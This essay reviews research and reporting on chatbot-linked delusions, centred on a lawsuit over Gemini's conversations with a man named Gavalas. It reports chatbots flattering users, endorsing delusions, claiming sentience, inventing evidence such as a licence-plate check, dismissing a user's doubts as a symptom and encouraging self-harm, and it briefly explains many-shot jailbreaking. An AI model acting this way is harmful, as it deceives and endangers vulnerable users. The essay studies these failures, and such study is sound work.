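To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 short conversations about a missed team lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia. A second played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it, and a third rated each message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. This is weak evidence about people, because the same model wrote both sides and rated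 the messages, and some of the simulated chatbots were told to reinforce the paranoia. They acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking and that much of their proposal is speculative.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with folie à deux may be "more figurative than accurate". In the classic description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a companion who is not psychotic. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and the user may be more seriously ill than the companion in the classic cases. Dohnány and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, explaining that by a chatbot's "beliefs" they mean only the role it is playing. Current diagnostic manuals also no longer list folie à deux as a separate disorder.

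The objection applies more to the name than to the loop, but the name could mislead doctors and families. Doctors traditionally treated the pair by separating them, expecting the healthier person's belief to fade. Taking away the chatbot may not be enough if the user is the one who is ill.

### Why agreement can look like evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a chatbot's agreement ought to count. It uses odds, so a belief held at 1% has odds of 1 to 99:

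posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

A man might think there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that someone is following him. He tells a chatbot, and it agrees that the signs are worrying. If he thinks this reply is twice as likely when he is being followed as when he isn't, his odds double. After seven such replies they are 128 to 99, or about 56%. After ten, which take only a few minutes, they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

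But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, the correct ratio is 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the man should still think the idea is 1% likely after ten thousand replies.

Real chatbots sometimes disagree with their users. Suppose a chatbot would agree with a user that he is being followed 95% of the time if he were and 90% of the time if he weren't. Each agreement should then multiply his odds of being followed by only about 1.06. Ten agreements, even if they were independent, would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.7%. A single disagreement would halve the odds, and it would take about thirteen agreements to cancel it. A user of a flattering chatbot should therefore pay most attention to the rare replies that contradict him, even though they are probably the ones he least wants to read.

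The replies are not independent either. The chatbot writes the second with the first in its context, so the second partly repeats the first. A user who counts each reply as separate evidence makes much the same mistake as the man Wittgenstein described, who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its news is true.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of user discussions, reports that some users complained ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

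The calculation simplifies how people update their beliefs. It shows only that a user who slightly overestimates the value of each reply as evidence can become nearly certain of a belief by repeating that mistake often enough.

### A model with a perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who applies Bayes' rule without error. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated conversations between a chatbot and a mathematical model of such a user.

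The user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" or "vaccines are dangerous". She starts by giving each a 50% chance. In every round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then sees two new facts, such as two headlines, and makes a claim about one of them. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true statement, so an honest report should change her odds by a factor of 1.5. She updates her belief before the next round.

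An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it is false. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement. If each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, she reaches that threshold once she has had twelve more replies for the false statement than against it.

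With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and the rate kept rising as that share increased. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to state first, although the chatbot was not programmed to promote either belief. A chatbot that made up claims at random also misled users, but less often, because its claims did not depend on their opinions. In this model, then, the feedback between user and chatbot added to the harm done by false information.

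Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common, but they still increased with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. For example, it might tell a user who fears vaccines about real allergic reactions but leave out the reassuring studies.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The warned user then estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user increasingly noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the problem. Warned users were easier to mislead with selected facts than with invented ones, probably because selection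 is harder to detect.

Some users have been suspicious and carried on anyway. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who thought he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him well before he gave up the belief. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. Torres also took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, so flattery may not have been the only thing affecting his judgement.

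The paper's title makes the result sound stronger than it is. The user who has had no warning reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and she hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but a mediocre reasoner who also talks to a sceptical brother might easily do better. The ideal user also starts out giving the false claim a 50% chance of being true, and few people would give those odds to the idea that a chatbot is a captive superintelligence. A user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often, although Chandra and colleagues report that sycophancy still makes the same kind of difference.

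### Experiments on sycophancy and certainty

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their current guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would learn nothing from a sequence like 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess was wrong.

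Of the participants who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 8.4% found it when the chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses, and 5.9% when it had no special instructions about which sequences to give. Both chatbots raised participants' confidence by about the same amount, even though most of their guesses were wrong.

The puzzle took about five minutes and participants had no emotional stake in it, so the experiment was very different from the development of a delusion. The comparison of confidence is also slightly unreliable, because 16% of those who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But the experiment shows that people can mistake examples chosen to fit their guess for a test of it.

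Batista and Griffiths also describe two experiments closer to everyday life. In one, by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In the other, by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Both studies used chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. It also notes that Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot with one built to be the opposite, so their experiment doesn't show how people would have fared without any chatbot.

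Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence against the loop, at least for most users. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not used a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still did not move further apart. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

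Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the chatbot's arguments and, on average, allow for its flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further towards the middle than others did, which fits that explanation. Gavalas was new to Gemini in August 2025 and may not have learned to allow for its flattery, although no published account says whether he had used other chatbots.

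These findings are reassuring about ordinary decisions, but they don't rule out rare harm. If a chatbot made one user in ten thousand delusional, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no such user. The participants also had brief conversations about clearly described problems. They could judge an argument about shares or charity for themselves, whereas Gavalas had no comparable way to judge what Gemini told him about a secret investigation.

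### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about actual delusional conversations. A Stanford-led team collected the logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users answered a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. Most of the messages whose model could be identified came from GPT-4o.

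The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. Reading every message would have taken too long, so they had one of Google's Gemini models apply the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. They then checked 560 of its decisions by hand.

On average across the 19 users, the chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages. It attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. It endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages, while users did so in 15.5% of theirs.

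The figure for grand significance is less reliable than those for claims of sentience and affirmation. In the hand-checked sample, most human raters agreed with 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini had marked as claims of sentience, and with 15 of the 18 it had marked as affirmation. They agreed with only 4 of the 13 it had marked as ascribing grand significance, and they often disagreed with one another about that code. If the same share of those marks was wrong throughout the logs, the true figure for grand significance would be closer to 12% than 37.5%.

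The study has no comparison group, which makes the 65% especially hard to interpret. Chatbots are generally encouraging, so the rate might be similar in the logs of people planning a holiday. The 21.2% is more informative because claims of sentience are presumably much less common in such logs. The study also excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often chatbot conversations involve delusions.

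Some of the individual stories closely resemble Gavalas's. One user went from discussing science fiction to believing that they had supernatural powers and that others were watching them, and talked about no longer paying the company that kept the chatbot "enslaved". Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A third showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on AI sentience, but it dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that the discovery had put them in danger.

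The chatbots dismissed contrary evidence outright in under 3% of their messages. Even so, these replies can matter a lot, because they can occur only when contrary evidence has come up, and that may be the user's best chance to give up the belief. Replies to thoughts of suicide or self-harm also matter, though users expressed such thoughts in only 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in about 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

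Gavalas's central belief, that his chatbot was sentient, is common in reports of chatbot-linked delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from users and people who knew them. Of the 102 that described delusions, 47 included a belief that the AI was conscious, compared with 18 that had religious themes.

### Who influences whom?

Counting messages cannot show whether the chatbots changed users' beliefs or merely went along with them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* by studying the order of messages in nearly the same set of logs. They asked how much a delusional message from one side raised the odds that later messages from either side would also be delusional, and how quickly this influence faded.

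| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The last column converts Mehta and colleagues' averages from logarithms into multiples. A user's delusional message affected the chatbot's next reply very strongly, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, with earlier delusional messages roughly tripling the odds of another.

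This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the explanation. In a long conversation, much of a chatbot's context is its own replies. Once it has written that agents are watching the user, another reply about the agents is consistent with the text so far, even if the user has changed the subject.

A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly better than one that left it out. Mehta and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation. If two people spend an hour discussing aliens, most of their messages will mention aliens, and each message will predict the next even if neither person is persuading the other. The labels also record only the content of each message, and a user may type something he half believes or keep a strong belief to himself.

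Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's side of the loop without putting patients at risk. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 of these users to newer models and varied how much of the earlier conversation the models could read. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how much similar material the chatbot had already written. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, an extra 350 messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A long context therefore makes the replies worse, at least on average, but how much those replies harm the user is still unknown.

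### The loop in the Gavalas log

Several of the published exchanges between Gavalas and Gemini fit the loop. In the licence-plate exchange, Gemini agreed with his suspicion and built on it, but its claim to have checked the plate matters more to the calculation. A real match in a government database would be strong evidence of surveillance, with a likelihood ratio far above 1, while an invented match has a ratio of 1. Gavalas had no easy way to tell them apart, and even a user who had learned to discount flattery might have accepted what looked like a fact. The claim about the hacked file server would have misled him in the same way.

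Gemini's claim that Gavalas's father was a foreign agent could also have strengthened the loop. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model gets information only from the chatbot, whereas Gavalas could also have asked his father, who knew him well and saw him at work. If Gavalas even partly believed the claim, he had reason not to ask his father about Xia, and to distrust the answer if he did.

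That claim is hard to explain as sycophancy, however. Gavalas wrote near the end that he still loved his father, so he was unlikely to want to hear that his father was a spy. On 2 October, when he wrote that he was afraid to die, some of Gemini's replies continued the story of "transference" instead of agreeing with him. The chatbot's own earlier messages, the strongest influence in Mehta and colleagues' analysis, explain these replies better than sycophancy does. This conclusion is tentative because the published excerpts rarely include what Gavalas had written immediately before Gemini's messages, and because Mehta and colleagues' logs, where the model was known, were mostly from ChatGPT.

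One objection is that Gavalas also steered the story. He named Xia and, according to NDTV, asked for the real companies and places in the missions. If the conversations were only the fantasy role play that Google describes, and he knew it, he would not have taken Gemini's agreement as evidence of anything, and the arithmetic would not apply.

At some point he evidently stopped treating it as fiction, since he drove to Doral with knives. Moore and colleagues' fiction writer made a similar change, and Mehta and colleagues observe that several conversations seemed to drift from role play into sincere belief. A user can therefore steer a story without keeping track of whether it is fiction, and he may not realise how much he is steering it. If a man tells a chatbot that he suspects a car is following him, and it replies with a detailed account of the car's occupants, he is likely to think he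 has discovered something, even though his own message prompted the account.

Gavalas's part in the story weakens the simplest version of the family's case, in which Gemini supplied the delusion and he only received it, but it does not show that he would have reached the same beliefs alone.

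## Does romantic attachment to a chatbot raise the risk?

Romantic attachment to a chatbot may raise the risk, but nobody seems to have followed people from the start of such a romance to see how many become delusional. Existing research mostly covers how people grow attached to chatbots, whether a voice makes them more attached, and what users in love write. Gavalas's attachment and delusions developed together over about seven weeks, but that timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

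### Affection, belief and delusion

Many people who love a chatbot know it is software. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews with people who date AI. One young woman had spent 11 months with a partner on ChatGPT. She called it her soulmate and lover, but also "virtual" and an "encyclopedia", so she presumably knew what it was.

A married woman known as Ayrin also fell in love with a ChatGPT persona, but FlowingData's summary of The New York Times's reporting mentions no delusions. She paid $200 a month for her account but had almost stopped using it within a few months. She developed feelings for a new friend, a man who had an AI partner of his own, and told her husband she wanted a divorce.

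A user who is attached to a chatbot may also come to believe that it is conscious and loves him back. That belief may be a mistake rather than a delusion, since many other users share it and the chatbot may have told him so. He goes further if he develops delusions around the love, such as believing that the chatbot's makers are holding it captive and that he has to rescue it. People can also arrive at extraordinary beliefs without any romance. Allan Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, and none of the accounts of his case describes a love affair.

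Gavalas seems to have moved from affection to belief to delusion. International Business Times UK reports that in mid-August he asked Gemini about upgrading for "true AI companionship" and that it encouraged him to upgrade. His wording suggests that he wanted a companion and still thought of Gemini as an AI. By 29 September he was on his way to Doral to collect what he believed was its body.

The nearest psychiatric diagnosis is erotomania. *De Clérambault's syndrome revisited* summarises the classic description, which the French psychiatrist Gatian de Clérambault published in 1921. The patient, usually a woman, believes that a man, generally of higher status, was the first to fall in love and make advances. She thinks he loves her more than she loves him, and she may not love him at all.

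Gavalas fits this pattern only partly. The complaint alleges that Gemini began the romance, and a superintelligence would have a higher status than any film star. But he loved Xia in return and seems to have cared about the romance more than anything else in his life.

Gavalas's evidence of being loved also differed from what is typical in erotomania, because he had written declarations of love from Gemini. *Same Gender Erotomania* defines the delusion as one that persists despite "little or no contact" with the supposed lover. *I tweet, therefore I am*, a review of research on social media and mental illness, covers five papers about patients with erotomania. In four of them, the patients read hidden meanings into the loved one's posts. Gavalas understood what Gemini had written but mistakenly believed that someone meant it.

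The belief that a chatbot loves its user is harder to correct than the same belief about a person. *Same Gender Erotomania* describes two women who became convinced that their psychiatrist was in love with them. The psychiatrist could tell them that she wasn't, but a chatbot playing a man's wife will probably tell him it loves him if he asks.

Romance fraud is a closer precedent, and *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud* treats it as a possible cause of a new form of erotomania. The swindler does declare love, so a victim who believes him is deceived, not delusional. Doctors would start to suspect a delusion if the victim kept believing after seeing proof of the fraud. Gavalas kept believing despite a missing truck and a useless door code, but Gemini explained both away, as a competent swindler would have done. It is therefore hard to say when he stopped being deceived and became delusional.

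### How people become attached

Estimates of how many people have such relationships depend heavily on the question asked. Kraft's *They Fell in Love With A.I. Chatbots — and Found Something Real* cites a study in which one in five American adults had had an "intimate encounter" with a chatbot, and reports that a Reddit forum for people with AI boyfriends has more than 85,000 weekly visitors. Moore and colleagues cite a national survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship.

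*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 37.2% considered it a companion and 3.1% a sexual partner. People who report an intimate encounter with a chatbot may have tried it once out of curiosity, and those who call it a companion may mean little more than that they find it useful. The share of people in a lasting romance with a chatbot is probably far below one in five.

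Some people form romantic relationships with chatbots that were not designed for romance. For this reason, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 people who had AI romances between the ages of 18 and 25, included partners on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Kraft writes that some people turned to a chatbot during hard times in their marriages, as Gavalas did.

Users report benefits. Kraft mentions "always-available support" and less loneliness, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, adds stress relief and a chance to practise conversation. Most of this evidence is short-term and self-reported, but people are good judges of whether they recently felt less lonely. The review also notes worries about privacy and over-reliance.

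In the best experiment on the longer-term effects, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

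On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

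Participants in the trial who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about anything. This is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it. However, the trial used prompts such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, which is very different from treating a chatbot as a spouse.

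The participants also used ChatGPT far less than Gavalas used Gemini. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Together they exchanged a little over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day, compared with roughly 120 a day in Gavalas's log.

In randomised trials, people became most attached to a chatbot that was moderately eager to form a bond, and less attached to a very eager one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trials, which compared versions of a model whose internal activity had been altered to make it more or less eager. With repeated use, the eager versions became less appealing, while people warmed to the more distant ones. Ayrin had a similar experience. After OpenAI's updates, ChatGPT became too agreeable for her, and she missed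 being told when she was wrong.

Gemini was calling Gavalas "my king" by September. If most people find such language off-putting, a man who welcomed it may have been unusually receptive, perhaps because he had just lost his wife or because he was becoming ill. The average result of a trial does not reliably predict how someone like him would respond.

### The voice hypothesis

Gavalas told Gemini it was "way too real" on the night he first used its voice mode. His family's case emphasises "affective dialog", a feature that detects emotion in the user's voice and responds to it, according to BGR's *Gemini 2.5's Huge Update*. If a user sounds frightened, for example, the chatbot might answer more gently.

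It isn't clear that Gavalas had affective dialog when he made the remark. To Vima associates the feature with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he got access to three days later. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes affective dialog as an option for developers building their own products on Gemini, which doesn't show whether it was on in the ordinary app.

Later in August, Google's *Gemini Live* promised more expressive speech "in the coming weeks", including a calmer voice for stressful topics. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported that this update was rolling out widely on 12 November, nearly six weeks after Gavalas died. He may have received some of it early, since Google promised subscribers on his plan early access to new features. But the voice that unsettled him on 12 August may have been the standard one.

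Edelson blames Gemini's persistent memory as well as its voice. He told AFP that the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained that memory, and he also mentioned the chatbot's response to tone (The Star's *Google sued by Florida family after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* (2026)).

In May 2025, Google said in *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* that spoken conversations with Gemini were on average five times longer than typed ones. Google attributed this to the new ways voice lets people get help, such as with a broken appliance. People may also choose voice when they already want a long talk. When Fang and colleagues assigned the format at random, people using the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day talking to the chatbot, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes spent by people using text. The study asked everyone to spend five minutes a day, which probably narrowed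 the gap, but much of Google's fivefold difference may still reflect who chooses to speak and what they want to talk about.

Researchers in Germany and Denmark have theorised that a move from text to voice could "further blur perceptual boundaries" between people and chatbots and worsen psychological harm, according to To Vima. They cite the speed and warmth of speech, and the fact that people understand it long before they can read. This is plausible, but their paper contains no data of its own. Chatbot-linked delusions were in the news when most people still typed to chatbots, so such delusions can occur without a voice.

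The MIT and OpenAI trial comes closest to testing the hypothesis, and its results do not support it. For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than the text group. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that users reading text can imagine whatever voice they like. But the advantages of voice disappeared with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

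Comparing people with the same amount of use may also hide some of the harm. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, adjusting for time spent removes part of the effect the hypothesis predicts.

In an exploratory result closer to Gavalas's situation, participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex finished the trial lonelier and more dependent than others. That difference was larger than the one between voice and text, but Fang and colleagues examined many factors, and some would have appeared important by chance. The trial did not measure delusions, so the main claim of the voice hypothesis remains untested.

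### Which came first?

In Moore and colleagues' chat logs, romance and long conversations went together. After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Romance might keep people talking, but longer conversations also give people more opportunity to fall in love. A few users may also have had a large influence on the result, because a single very long romance contributes thousands of romantic messages to the calculation.

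Users and chatbots also encouraged each other's romantic messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user could take such replies as evidence that the chatbot is conscious.

The same analysis found that users were less than half as likely as usual to express a delusion just after a romantic message. People may simply talk about one thing at a time. But some users in the study formed a friendship with the chatbot and believed they were inventing fantastical technologies together, while others had a love affair with a lot of erotic role play. If love were the main route to delusion, one would expect fewer people in the first group. (The study is inconsistent about how many of its 19 users expressed romantic interest, giving both 15 and 19.)

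There are at least three ways to explain why attachment and delusion occur together. The attachment may lead to the delusion, the delusion may lead to the attachment, or isolation and loss may lead to both.

Attachment could lead to delusion because a person in love has a strong reason to want the chatbot to be real and spends more time with it. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that dependence on a chatbot may work like a behavioural addiction that interacts with a vulnerability to psychosis. A person in love may also fear losing the chatbot. Moore and colleagues found that users often worried about their chatbot being erased, and that this seemed to feed delusions about the companies that made it. Gavalas's war to free Xia fits this well. Still, one in five American adults is more than 50 million people. Even if only a small fraction of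 them are in love, very few can have developed delusions like his, so attachment is not enough by itself.

Delusion could also come before the attachment. Someone who is becoming psychotic may find special meaning everywhere, including in a chatbot's compliments. Buck and Maheux describe a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became fixated on an AI called Juliet. He came to believe that OpenAI's executives had killed her, threatened to kill them, and died after attacking police with a knife. His illness predated his attachment to Juliet, but the attachment may have made it much more dangerous.

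A survey offers broader evidence. Its questionnaire measures early psychotic symptoms and how distressing they are. A score of 20 or more suggests a raised risk of psychosis, though it is not a diagnosis.

| Respondents who | Average score | Average score of other AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 20.8 | 11.1 |
| Saw AI as a friend | 18.7 | 11.3 |
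| Saw AI as a companion | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Used AI several times a day | 21.8 | 12.7 |

People with an AI partner had high symptom scores, but so did those who treated AI as a therapist or used it several times a day. Romance may therefore be one sign of heavy, emotional use rather than a special danger. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the symptoms or the relationships came first.

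Gavalas was separated from his wife and talking to Gemini about her, so isolation and loss are the simplest explanation for how his attachment began. He was not isolated in the usual sense, though, because he ran a business and saw his father at work. Loss may explain the attachment, but it does not by itself explain his beliefs about federal agents and a robot on a cargo flight.

The separation fits the other explanations too. It could have made him want a companion, whose love then drew him into the story. If he was already becoming ill, the illness could have contributed to the breakdown of his marriage. Most likely, the loss made him receptive to Xia and loving her made the later claims matter more to him, but an illness could already have started.

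The order of events in August might help settle this. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint alleges that once Gavalas began using the voice mode, Gemini adopted a persona he hadn't requested and talked as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth. Strange claims may therefore have appeared as early as the romance did. If Gavalas had said something equally strange just before the asteroids came up, he may already have been unwell, but the case for attachment and loss would be stronger if he had only been talking about his wife.

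## Why did Gemini's safeguards not end the conversations, and do newer models do better?

Gemini's safeguards seem to have changed some of its replies without stopping the story. It sometimes reminded Gavalas that it was an AI or referred him to a crisis hotline, and then went back to speaking as Xia. Newer models do better in tests, but in the spring of 2026 Google's still did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The tests are also all much shorter than his conversations.

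### Reminders, referrals and flags

The complaint and Google describe the same log in opposite ways. The complaint, as quoted by Angelo, alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human intervened. Google replied in its statement that Gemini had "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a hotline "many times". The Wall Street Journal's April analysis of the log found at least 12 attempts to bring him back to reality and seven mentions of a hotline, after which the story resumed.

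The Journal's count is the most useful because neither party made it. If none of these messages overlap, they make up 19 of the 4,732 the Journal counted, or about one in 250. "Many times" is a fair description of the number, but the reminders were a small share of the messages.

The complaint claims that nothing detected a risk. But according to the Miami Herald, it also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, about once a day, and that Google never restricted it. Chow reports that these "sensitive query" flags came from messages about self-harm and violence, so the systems were evidently detecting a risk. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the lawyers may mean that no detection ever led to action.

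It is unclear whether a flag sends a message to a human reviewer or only labels it for later statistics, so the 38 flags do not show that an employee saw the warnings. A single flag could also be a false alarm, set off by a crime novelist or a worried nurse. But 38 flags on one account in five weeks would have justified a human review, and a computer could have counted them. How practical such reviews are depends on how many other accounts collect as many flags, which only Google knows.

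The three accounts can all be true if the safeguards were not connected. Gemini's replies occasionally included reminders and referrals, and a separate system recorded flags, but neither switched off the persona or brought in a human.

### Was it role play?

A Google spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play. But according to the complaint, when Gavalas asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing, it answered no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Dissociation is the psychiatric term for feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings. If the quotation is accurate, Gemini described a sensible doubt as a symptom, which gave Gavalas a reason not to raise it again.

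A chatbot can treat a conversation as fiction while the user takes it as fact. Moore and colleagues found an example in *DelusionEval*, where they replayed real delusional conversations to newer models. In a conversation about AI sentience, Qwen3.5 wrote in its reasoning, before replying, that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. A user who read only the reply would have missed this distinction.

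If Gemini was doing something similar, it denied that this was a game because it was playing a character who thought she was real, and that character would say no if her husband asked. This is a guess, since nobody has published Gemini's reasoning from August. But asking a chatbot whether a story is real is a poor test, because it may answer in character.

Google's description of the conversations as a game is also hard to reconcile with its defence of the safeguards. If both sides were plainly playing, there was little need to refer him to a crisis hotline. The referrals suggest that Gemini sometimes treated his distress as sincere. After 29 September, Gemini also had his report that he had gone to Doral with knives. He may still have asked the August question playfully.

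### Why a reminder did not last

Gavalas believed that Xia was a conscious AI whom Google was holding captive, so the reminder that Google emphasises, that she was an AI, did not contradict him. A better reminder would have addressed the claims he was acting on, for example by telling him that there was no robot and that Gemini could not look up a licence plate. Some of the 12 attempts that the Journal counted may have done this.

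Even a good correction was only one message against hundreds that Gemini had written as Xia. If Gavalas then wrote to Xia as though nothing had happened, the most likely continuation was probably another reply from Xia. He could also argue with Gemini. Google's motion to dismiss describes an exchange in which Gemini tried to end the conversation and Gavalas told it that it had misinterpreted him.

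Mehta and colleagues analysed donated chat logs and found that a chatbot's delusional messages can have a lasting effect on what it writes later. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of another at least sevenfold. Users' earlier messages had that large an effect on their own later ones less than 3% of the time. Once a chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high, with a detectable link across 17 of its messages.

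Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids one. They did not study the effect of corrections, so it is unclear how many reminders would break the pattern.

### Long conversations and memory

A language model picks up patterns from its context as well as from its training. People who want to break a chatbot's rules deliberately exploit this through many-shot jailbreaking, in which they fill the context with examples of the forbidden behaviour to make the model more likely to continue it. A user in love with a persona such as Xia may do much the same by accident, because each message from the persona adds another example of how it replies to the context.

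Moore and colleagues measured the effect of longer conversations on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. An extra 100 messages made delusional replies more common, raised the rate of romantic and other attachment-related replies by about six percentage points, and lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about four points.

There is less evidence about memory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that memory at first makes a chatbot seem more helpful, but that guardrails seem to become "more fragile" as conversations go on. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, found that ChatGPT used stored details about users to personalise its tone and content but did not add warnings or referrals, even though some of the profiles recorded chronic illness or mental distress. If Gemini's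 memory worked the same way, it would have kept Xia's story going without making the replies more cautious.

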